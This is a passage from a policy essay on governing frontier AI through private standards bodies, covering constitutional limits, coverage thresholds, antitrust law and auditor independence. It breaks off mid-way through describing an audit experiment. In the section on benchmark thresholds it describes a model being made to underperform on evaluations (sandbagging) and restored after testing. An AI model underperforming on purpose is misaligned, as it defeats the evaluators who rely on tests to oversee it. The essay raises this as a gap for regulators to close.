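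*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned when the SEC must review a decision by FINRA to expel a firm. FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of mistreating its customers. While that case was under appeal, FINRA concluded that Alpine was disobeying an order to stop and opened a fast-track proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and a brokerage that has to close for several months may have no business left even if it wins its appeal. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until then.

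The ruling was narrower than Alpine had hoped, because the judges let FINRA's proceeding continue and did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional. The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, so they judged only who was likely to win. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left the decision standing. Later that month, in a case about telephone subsidies, it allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company's financial projections because the commission kept the final decision.

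For an AI body, the nearest thing to expulsion is an order not to release a model. A private body that could impose one immediately, with agency review only months later, would be open to the challenge that Alpine brought. A developer could also argue that the matter is urgent, since a three-month delay can make it lose its lead over a rival. Congress could address this by having the private body run the tests and recommend a decision, and having an agency issue the order within a few days. The agency would then need staff who could understand the results quickly. If it approved every recommendation without examining it, a developer could argue in court that the private body was really making the decisions.

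In the abstract of *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas finds "a serious argument" for delegating substantial authority to private experts but calls it incomplete. Frazier writes that the history of audited self-regulation contains recurring failures and constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

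A purely voluntary body, as SAFA would be, largely avoids the constitutional difficulty because its members are bound only by agreement and can leave. The difficulty would arise if a later law made SAFA's standards compulsory for Meta or for a developer of open models that had no vote on them. Such a company would have much the same complaint as the coal producers of 1936.

### Can self-regulation replace public oversight?

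Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws on the history of financial crises to argue that self-regulation cannot replace public oversight of AI. He made the argument in a September 2026 report for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank.

Finance offers evidence for that view. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest American investment banks under a voluntary programme. In 2008 one went bankrupt and two sold themselves to rivals to avoid doing the same. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that September, saying it was now clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". The failure is evidence against any arrangement, public or private, that a company may leave when supervision becomes inconvenient. It is not evidence against private bodies in particular, because the supervisors were public officials. The White House accord is closer to such an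 arrangement than FINRA is.

FINRA's oversight is compulsory, unlike the SEC's programme, but its critics still find it too lenient. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label the riskiest firms "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases and may be inclined to see wrongdoing, but it used public records that others can check. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also accused FINRA of favouring the brokers who pay for it. These complaints are about how strictly FINRA uses its powers, which a stricter SEC could help change.

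Supporters of private bodies reply that the government could not do better. Frazier's abstract gives several of their reasons. The companies have far more AI expertise than the government. Regulatory procedure is too slow for the technology, or else officials act arbitrarily. The science of testing needs investment on a scale that does not suit present government institutions. Other countries might also accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run solely by the US government.

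The argument from expertise is correct about the United States at present. CAISI has struggled to keep a director, and the administration dropped its original choice for the job, Colin Burns, over past work at Anthropic. But dropping Burns was a political decision. The British government built a testing institute, and Frazier cites its work on unsanctioned behaviour by AI models as evidence of the danger. A state that wants technical staff and will pay for them can evidently get some, though perhaps not as many as the companies have.

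The record on speed is mixed. Officials produced the testing framework under the June order in about two months, much faster than ordinary rule-making, but they did it in confidence. A private body might work as quickly and publish its methods. But if it gained FINRA's legal powers, it would also take on FINRA's procedures, under which an agency approves rules and hears appeals. Much of private bodies' speed comes from their lack of power over anybody. The agency could preserve some of that speed by approving a general rule, such as "test for help with biological weapons by the best current method", and leaving the choice of method to the body's experts.

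The complaint that officials act arbitrarily has the best recent evidence, since two leading developers had trouble releasing their products in a single summer when no published standard applied. A public agency with written rules and a duty to give reasons would also address that complaint, so it is an argument for settled rules, whether a public or a private body sets them.

Steele's conclusion and the Hassabis plan are closer than they appear, because Steele objects to self-regulation as a substitute for public oversight, and Hassabis proposed federal oversight and an eventual legal requirement. The objection applies much more strongly to what followed in September, when one group of companies signed a pledge without penalties and another planned a standards body without a government supervisor. Judging by American nuclear power, voluntary and regulatory bodies can support each other.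 After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant operators founded their own institute to inspect plants, and many observers credit it with raising standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had the power to shut a plant down throughout that time.

### When each arrangement makes sense

A voluntary pledge suits a period when nobody knows exactly what to require and the legislature will not act. Companies can agree to one in weeks and revise it without a court case. It works best when there are few companies, all the serious ones have signed, and the text sets a date for binding rules to replace it. The White House accord involves few companies, but two large ones stayed out, and its dates are for hiring auditors and setting internal standards, not for moving to law.

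A supervised private body makes more sense once tests are good enough to enforce but still change every few months, because a public agency alone would struggle to keep them current. It needs a law that makes membership compulsory and a supervisor with its own technical staff. If the SEC supervised the body without hiring new staff, the arrangement would meet the formal need for a supervisor and might satisfy a court for a while, but the SEC would have to take the body's word on every technical question.

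A system of licensed verifiers would need enough competent firms to choose from, enough developers to keep those firms in business, and some result that the government could measure. Frontier AI currently has perhaps half a dozen obvious customers, and losing one of them could ruin a verifier. Licensing looks more promising for the thousands of companies that build products on frontier models, where harms are more frequent and easier to count.

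The European approach is possible when a legislature can agree on broad duties but not on technical details, and when its market is too large for developers to abandon. The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois are a first step toward it. If a consortium wrote precise testing rules, these states could refer to them in their next laws.

The case for a public agency is strongest where a single release could do irreversible harm and a test can identify that harm reliably enough to justify a ban. Some dangers may meet both conditions well before others. Congress could give an agency power to block the release of a model that demonstrably helps novices make a biological weapon, and leave subtler risks to a private body's standards until the tests improve. It could also begin by making it unlawful to release a frontier model that the developer has refused to submit for testing, since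 that rule does not depend on mature science.

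## Deciding who is covered, and staying within competition law

A law against releasing untested frontier models has to define "frontier", and so does a consortium that expects its members to test such models. Companies near the edge of the definition will look for ways to stay outside it. The companies that write the definition may also compete with those it affects, and competition law restricts what competitors can agree to.

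### Four ways to draw the line

Most legislators have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, to decide who is covered. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold at which the EU's extra duties begin. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, so a regulator or consortium can have months of warning.

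Compute is a worse guide to what the model will be able to do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each. That comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. A company can improve a model without crossing a compute threshold by using better data or by training a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). It can also let the model reason for longer when answering, which uses compute only after training.

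Lawmakers have closed some of these gaps. California counts later fine-tuning toward the total. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses none.

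Benchmark scores measure ability more directly. Hassabis would use a regularly updated set of benchmarks to decide which models are "Frontier-class", which would cover a cheap but capable model like R1. However, scores are available only after training, when the developer's own staff may already be using the model. A developer could also make its model underperform on purpose (sandbagging) or submit it without the tools that customers will get. Secret tests make sandbagging harder but do not prevent it, since a developer could weaken a model's answers on all of virology and restore them after the test.

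Hassabis expects companies to want the label, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. That may be true of a start-up looking for customers while participation is voluntary, but it is less likely once the label requires companies to hand over a model 30 days before launch and risk failing the test.

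If updates to the benchmarks raise the threshold as the best models improve, a model that could help a novice grow a virus in March may no longer count as frontier by December, although it is just as dangerous. A body could use a rising threshold to decide where to focus most of its testing, but it would need a fixed threshold for each specific danger.

Revenue is the easiest measure to check. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This covers Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary. But a well-funded laboratory may have almost no sales. Investors valued the start-up Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released a product. Revenue is a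 sensible basis for fees and paperwork because it shows who can afford compliance staff, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is.

The last option is to cover only the companies that join. A company can then stay outside by doing nothing, as Microsoft and Amazon did with the White House accord. Companies that join voluntarily tend to be those that already do most of what the rules require.

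These measures work better in combination. Compute can trigger an early notice to the body, tests of specific dangers can then determine which duties apply, and revenue can determine how much a company pays. A power to designate models that these measures miss is also necessary. A private body should probably not hold that power alone, because its members would be deciding which of their competitors to burden.

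### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, so testing before release matters more for these models than for those that run only on their developers' computers. Hassabis told Axios in July 2026 that dangerous cyber capabilities, and far graver biological and nuclear threats, could appear in open models within 18 months, beyond any government's control.

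Exempting open models would let any company escape the rules by publishing its weights. The EU spares open models some paperwork but makes no exception for those with systemic risk. Open-weight developers could not meet every rule for closed models, however, because they cannot monitor all their users or withdraw a faulty version. Removing a model's refusals takes little computing power, so a standard could instead require that an open model be safe enough to release even without them. This test would be harder to pass, and some open-weight developers will see it as a disguised ban.

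Responsibility for modified models is also awkward to assign. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Very little fine-tuning comes near that threshold, so the original developer keeps most of the duties even when others decide how the model is changed.

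Hassabis would apply the frontier test to foreign models too, with access to the American market as the incentive to comply. That incentive could work for a Chinese company that sells subscriptions in the United States. But if a company gives its weights away, the law can stop American cloud providers from hosting them but can hardly stop individuals from running them. American auditors are also unlikely to get into a Chinese laboratory to read its training records.

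Testing the models is easier, since anyone can download and examine open weights without the developer's consent. CAISI, the US testing office, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. A consortium could do the same, which would at least warn businesses considering the models. Some Chinese developers have also accepted international commitments, as Zhipu did at Seoul in 2024, but that gave nobody a right to inspect the companies.

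### Why agreements among rivals are risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The government can prosecute the worst cases as crimes, and customers can sue for three times their loss.

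AI developers compete mainly on how capable their models are and how soon they release them. If three of them agree to delay their next models by six months, a customer who pays for the best available model gets a weaker one than competition would have produced. The companies also save on training costs, because none has to worry that the others will move ahead. They might have excellent safety reasons, but the agreement would look much like a cartel's limit on output.

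Carmakers have already faced this problem. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American manufacturers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required; Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers would be holding back a potentially dangerous technology rather than one that protects the public. That difference matters morally, but the legal problem remains because rivals would still be agreeing on how fast to improve a product.

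### What the law asks of standards bodies

Standards also involve agreements among rivals, but courts usually tolerate them because they make products safer and easier for customers to compare. Two Supreme Court cases show the limits of that tolerance.

In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for a scheme by volunteers on one of its subcommittees, because they had appeared to speak with its authority. The society had written a safety code for boilers, and Hydrolevel had begun to sell a new device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer of such devices sat on the relevant subcommittee and worked with its chairman on an inquiry about them. The chairman's reply implied that Hydrolevel's design was unsafe, and the manufacturer's sales staff showed the reply to customers. The society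 argued unsuccessfully that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. An AI standards body would face the same risk if a committee chair employed by Google issued an interpretation of the standard under which a rival's safeguards failed.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), Indian Head made plastic pipes to protect electrical wiring and wanted them approved under a fire-safety association's electrical code, which many state and local governments copied into law. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal to approve plastic pipes lost by four votes. Allied, the largest steel-pipe maker, claimed the protection companies have when they lobby a government. The Supreme Court rejected that claim because the association was a private body whose members had money at stake. The steel companies had technically followed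 the association's rules, so a written procedure is not enough if one group can recruit enough members to decide the vote.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gave standards bodies limited antitrust protection. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time is liable only for actual damages, rather than the usual triple damages. This protection also covers checking products against the standard. To qualify, a body must develop voluntary consensus standards through an open process, with a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal. A body in which three developers held all the votes would struggle to show a balance of interests. The act does not protect the companies that take part, or exchanges of information about prices and sales.

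The EU reaches a similar position through different legal rules. Its treaty bans agreements that restrict competition unless their benefits meet set conditions. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally escapes the ban if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms. An agreement that doesn't meet all four of these conditions is not automatically illegal, but the companies must assess its effects themselves and accept the risk of a fine.

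Competition law is therefore most lenient toward standards that companies are free to ignore. But a safety consortium wants to bind its members, and the more it does so, the more it needs either good evidence that its rules are necessary or a government to impose them.

### Sorting a consortium's acts by risk

| What the members do | Legal risk | Main concern | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
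| Publish test methods | Low | The method may favour the members' own designs | Open comment, and freedom to use another method |
| Share data on vulnerabilities | Low to moderate | Details may reveal future products | Neutral staff who pass on only the technical facts |
| Refuse to certify a rival | Moderate to high | Customers may avoid an uncertified model | Published criteria, independent assessors and an appeal |
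| Agree release dates | Very high | Members stop racing to launch | Each company decides its own dates |
| Agree a slowdown | Very high | Customers get weaker products | A legal duty or a formal exemption |

The American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing warnings about ways to bypass a model's safeguards is closely comparable. The risk grows when companies move from discussing flaws in released models to discussing models they plan to launch. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warned that an alliance whose members shared sensitive information and best practices to defend against AI threats risked violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

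Refusing certification is riskier under competition law because it can shut a competitor out of the market. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas association had used unfair tests to deny its heater a seal of approval, and that utilities would not supply gas for heaters without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. Refusing an AI certificate would have a similar effect if insurers or government buyers required one.

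A standard can delay releases without setting a date for them. Suppose it requires every developer to complete a virology test and fix what the test finds. One company might take two weeks and another ten, but each would still gain by working faster. If they instead agreed that nobody would launch before 1 June, they would gain nothing by finishing early. The test requirement is much easier to defend under competition law, provided the test is necessary and takes no longer than it must.

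Ordinary precautions help with most of the items in the table. Antitrust counsel should approve agendas, attend meetings and stop discussions of prices, customers, training schedules or launch plans. Independent staff can collect confidential information and give members only combined results. Minutes and published reasons make it easier to show later why a committee rejected a rival's proposal. None of these precautions would make an agreement lawful if its purpose was to slow the members down.

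### The "cartel" charge

In September 2026 such an agreement became a real possibility. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

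Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, answered on 13 September in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. Gomez accepted that AI has serious risks and needs guardrails, but objected that a few dominant companies were asking to write the safety rules, set the speed of progress and have competition law relaxed, all at once. Gomez accused them of "using fear under the pretext of protecting the public" and called the result "a cartel by any other name". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made a similar charge, according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

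Gomez offered two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating firms a special status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. The commission later recognised a few others, but mergers had brought the number back to three by 2000. Those three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules after arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced their vehicles because the vehicles were complex and safety-critical.

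The ratings example is a good warning for SAFA, the planned standards authority, which could set auditor qualifications that are hard for newcomers to meet. It is weaker evidence against private standards in general, because a public agency created that barrier. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies it criticises. But the complaint about who writes the rules would still be valid even if Cohere's models fell below every threshold.

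The larger companies do not seem to have answered Gomez directly. Two days after the post, Altman told a conference that it was "great for our industry" to want to coordinate and have enough time to work safely, according to AFP's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Amodei had replied more fully to an earlier version of the charge in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. His examples were SB 53's revenue threshold, lighter tests for models behind the frontier, and a slowdown that would restrain only the best models while others caught up.

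Amodei overstated one of these examples, because SB 53 only partly exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. His general point is reasonable, because a rule that binds only the leaders helps their challengers. But it does not settle who should write the rule, and antitrust law also protects customers, who would wait longer for better models whether or not Cohere gained.

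Competition officials were closer to Gomez's view. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson thought the regulations would protect the incumbents from new rivals. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration later took a similar position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article described the request to Congress and regulators as one for a broad exemption, rather than the narrow one in Amodei's essay.

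### Could developers lawfully slow down together?

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) described the alleged victims as paying subscribers. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' support as acceptance. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several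 weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk.

The case has an obvious gap, because several weeks of talks about a standards body do not prove a pact to slow down. Companies may express the same views in public, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to offer facts that suggest an actual agreement, beyond similar behaviour. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something. Executives still have reason to be careful. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher, for using a public earnings call to invite its rival to end a price war, although the rival never accepted.

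If the companies did make a firm agreement, safety would be an uncertain defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that a group cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers could try to distinguish their case by showing that a short, specific delay made their products trustworthy enough to sell. This argument would be easier to make for a delay tied to one failed test than for a general slowdown.

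The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a special exemption. Many thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to ever letting officials weigh lost competition against other social benefits. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argued that companies have more room for joint safety work than people debating a waiver suggest.

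The Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would be useful for a testing scheme, but neither it nor an informal request from the White House would stop customers from suing. Oil companies that bought up surplus petrol in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them, but in 1940 the Supreme Court held that this gave the companies no immunity.

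Europe offers companies even less assurance in advance, and an American waiver would not protect them from a European fine. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and that its only soft safe harbour for competitors' standards covers sustainability. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but nobody had asked it for clearance when Amodei's essay appeared.

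Each developer may slow down for any reason, as long as it has not agreed with the others to do so. A government can also order all of them to wait, which makes an agreement unnecessary. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or create a supervised body with express power over the pace of releases. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let brokers keep fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority over those rates. The slowdown that Hassabis would allow the standards body to coordinate is much safer legally under that kind of law than under SAFA as reported.

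Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might serve in an emergency. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants an antitrust defence. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement could achieve the same purpose, and the government supervises the meetings. Nobody has used it to hold back a technology, and doing so would require an administration that believed AI was dangerous. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" two days after Amodei's essay.

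## Keeping the board, the money and the auditors independent

A consortium can satisfy competition law and still go easy on its members. Regulated industries often come to steer the bodies that oversee them, a process known as capture, which seldom requires bribery. A board member may hope for a job at a member company, a large member may supply a third of the budget, and an auditor may need the client to renew its contract next year.

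### Who sits on the board

FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, and small, medium-sized and large firms vote separately so that the biggest brokers cannot fill every seat. The board itself appoints the public governors from candidates that its nominating committee recommends. Public governors must have no material business relationship with a broker or dealer.

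These rules keep brokers in the minority, but industry governors still help choose who represents the public. They may keep harsh critics of brokers off the shortlist.

Public governors can also grow closer to the industry after they join. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy reported in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) that people still worry about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board as a whole moves away from the public's priorities.

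They give no example from FINRA, but the same thing could easily happen in AI. A professor might join the board with no ties to any developer. Two years later the professor might accept a consulting fee from one developer or found a start-up that depends on another's model, while former students take jobs at a third. Checking for conflicts only at appointment would miss all of these ties.

Hassabis proposed a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he did not say how many seats they would have or who would choose them. At SAFA, the companies' own working group is considering who should hold the top posts. One candidate, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Li reports that David Friedberg, a venture capitalist, is also a candidate. Such ties do not show that either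 would favour a developer, and most people who understand the work have some because the field is so small. But if three developers chose the chair and could presumably replace them, the chair would find it hard to rule against all three.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), rather than the accounting industry, appoints all five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Exactly two members must be or have been certified accountants. Members work full time and may not take money from accounting firms, apart from fixed retirement payments.

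The PCAOB's members depend on politicians instead. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC can remove them at will. The SEC dismissed the chairman in 2021, and the next permanent chair resigned in 2025 at the request of the SEC's new leadership. Members of an AI body who served on those terms might hesitate to criticise a developer that the White House favoured. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author founded AVERI, suggests letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls the body. This would suit a body with international standards, but the American government may not want foreign officials choosing people who see unreleased American models.

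An AI consortium could start with a public majority on its board and add protections that FINRA's rules do not guarantee. Outside groups such as scientific academies, consumer groups and governments could each fill some of the public seats. Members could serve one long term, so that nobody has to please the industry to win a second, and could declare their shares, fees and job offers every year. Committees should also have a public majority. In the Hydrolevel case, a competitor's employee harmed the company through a subcommittee that the engineering society's leaders were hardly watching. Public members also need their own technical staff, because a part-time board that gets all its information from the developers will usually come to agree with them.

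### Who pays for the body

A funder can restrain an overseer without having a seat on its board, as happened in American accounting in 2000. The profession's trade association funded the Public Oversight Board, a panel of respected outsiders that supervised accounting firms' reviews of one another. When the SEC asked the panel to investigate whether the large firms were obeying the rules on auditor independence, the association's committee said it would not pay for the work. The panel voted to dissolve in January 2002, weeks after Enron went bankrupt.

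A levy on members carries this risk whenever members can refuse to pay. If SAFA's three founders shared its costs equally, each could remove a third of the budget by leaving. Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer to smaller members, but it would make the body depend even more on the largest. Members could reduce the risk by paying several years in advance, or by signing contracts that oblige them to keep paying for some time after they leave.

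A law can make the levy compulsory. Congress requires listed companies to fund the PCAOB in proportion to their market value, and the SEC approves its budget each year. Thousands of companies share the cost, and none can withhold its share over an inspection it dislikes. Frontier developers are too few to dilute one another's influence like this, but a law could still set the formula for their fees. Compulsory fees don't remove every suspicion of favouritism. Brokers must pay FINRA, yet Kahn reports that whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase.

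A publicly funded body doesn't need the developers' money, but it depends on the legislature's budget. Public money can pay for serious work. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has far less. But a government can cut the money after an unwelcome finding, or because a new minister has other priorities. Public pay scales also make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff.

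An endowment would give the body the most freedom, since nobody can take back a gift it has already received. But if it spent 4% of its value each year, it would need about £1.65 billion to match the British institute's budget. At the same rate, the Frontier Model Forum's $12 million AI Safety Fund would yield $480,000 a year, enough for perhaps two or three senior researchers.

Gifts can also create conflicts of interest, because much of the money available for AI safety comes from people or foundations that hold shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the field's largest donors, was an early investor in Anthropic. A donor who has given an endowment has less control than one who renews a grant every year, but probably chose the first trustees.

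### Three functions, three sources of money

Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three functions, keep them structurally and financially separate from the outset, and let industry pay for only some of it.

The first function is to write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral funders from outside the industry would pay for this work. They write that "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence how standards for those companies are set. For a standard on biological weapons, for example, the people who decide which virology test score calls for extra safeguards would have no financial link to any developer whose model might reach that score.

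The companies would fund the shared software and equipment for running tests, and could also lend engineers to build them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest working through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Every evaluator could use the same tools, so their results would be easier to compare.

Under this proposal, institutions with a record of serving the public interest would be responsible for evaluation. An institution like RAND, which has expertise in national security and can do classified research, could be paired with one like the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil and political rights. The two would coordinate evaluators already working in governments, non-profits and universities. Developers would sign agreements that combine several years of funding with access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw the funding or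 the access.

Under the three-part plan, industry could supply most of the total funding, as Hassabis thinks it must, without paying the people who set the pass marks. The main cost of writing specifications is salaries. Thirty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $12 million a year, which a few foundations or a small government grant could cover. Testing, which industry could fund, costs much more, especially if evaluators run many copies of a large model for weeks.

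The main disagreement is about structure. Hassabis would leave all of this to one body that the companies mostly fund. Nguyen and colleagues think that public governors alone cannot offset the influence of that much industry money, and they compare the arrangement to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings before 2008. They also expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting standards from an industry-funded American body. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start.

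The three-part plan also has problems. Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would supply the neutral money, and a strict reading of their rule would exclude donors whose fortunes come from AI shares. The Center for Democracy & Technology has long accepted donations from technology companies. Separate funding also cannot prevent influence through expertise. If the company-funded tools make some dangers easier to measure than others, specification writers will tend to write about those. They will also need to ask developers how the models work. Still, separate funding puts them in a much better position, because they can ignore a developer's advice without losing their salaries.

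### How paying the auditor biases the result

In most audit markets, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. This can bias the auditor even when the fee does not depend on a good result, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt. Some psychologists think auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

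Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known failure. Banks packaged thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate their safety. A bank could show the same deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, so a strict agency lost the business. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

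Payment cannot explain the whole failure, because ratings analysts also misjudged the housing market, as did many investors who were risking their own money. Two studies summarised in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggest that it explains part. One found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the sale, and that the size of the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The other compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

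In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge banks in advance for their work. An agency could then earn something even when a bank disliked its opinion. But the banks still chose the agency, so agencies still benefited from a reputation for generous ratings.

Auditors are less independent when they also sell other services to the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, according to Brundage and colleagues. A critical audit would have put both payments at risk, and Andersen's auditors sometimes had to assess work that its consultants had helped to design.

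An internal team faces even more pressure, because the company controls its members' careers. In internal surveys of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. The internal teams that the White House accord requires may find faults early, but outsiders have little reason to treat their approval as independent.

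Besides money, frontier developers can reward evaluators with access to their models. Philanthropy pays for some of the evaluators' work, but all of them need a developer's permission to study a model before release. An evaluator who publishes a damaging report may be refused access to the next model. Even if a neutral fund paid every auditor, that pressure could remain unless developers also had to grant access to whichever auditor the fund sent.

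### The experiment in Gujarat

Critics of the auditee-pays model usually cite scandals, which cannot show what would have happened if someone else had chosen the auditor. Duflo and colleagues tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants there to hire an auditor every year. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the regulator. They needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper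 measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this type of audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 plants in the old system and moved 233, which they had picked at random, into a reformed one. They made four changes for the second group:

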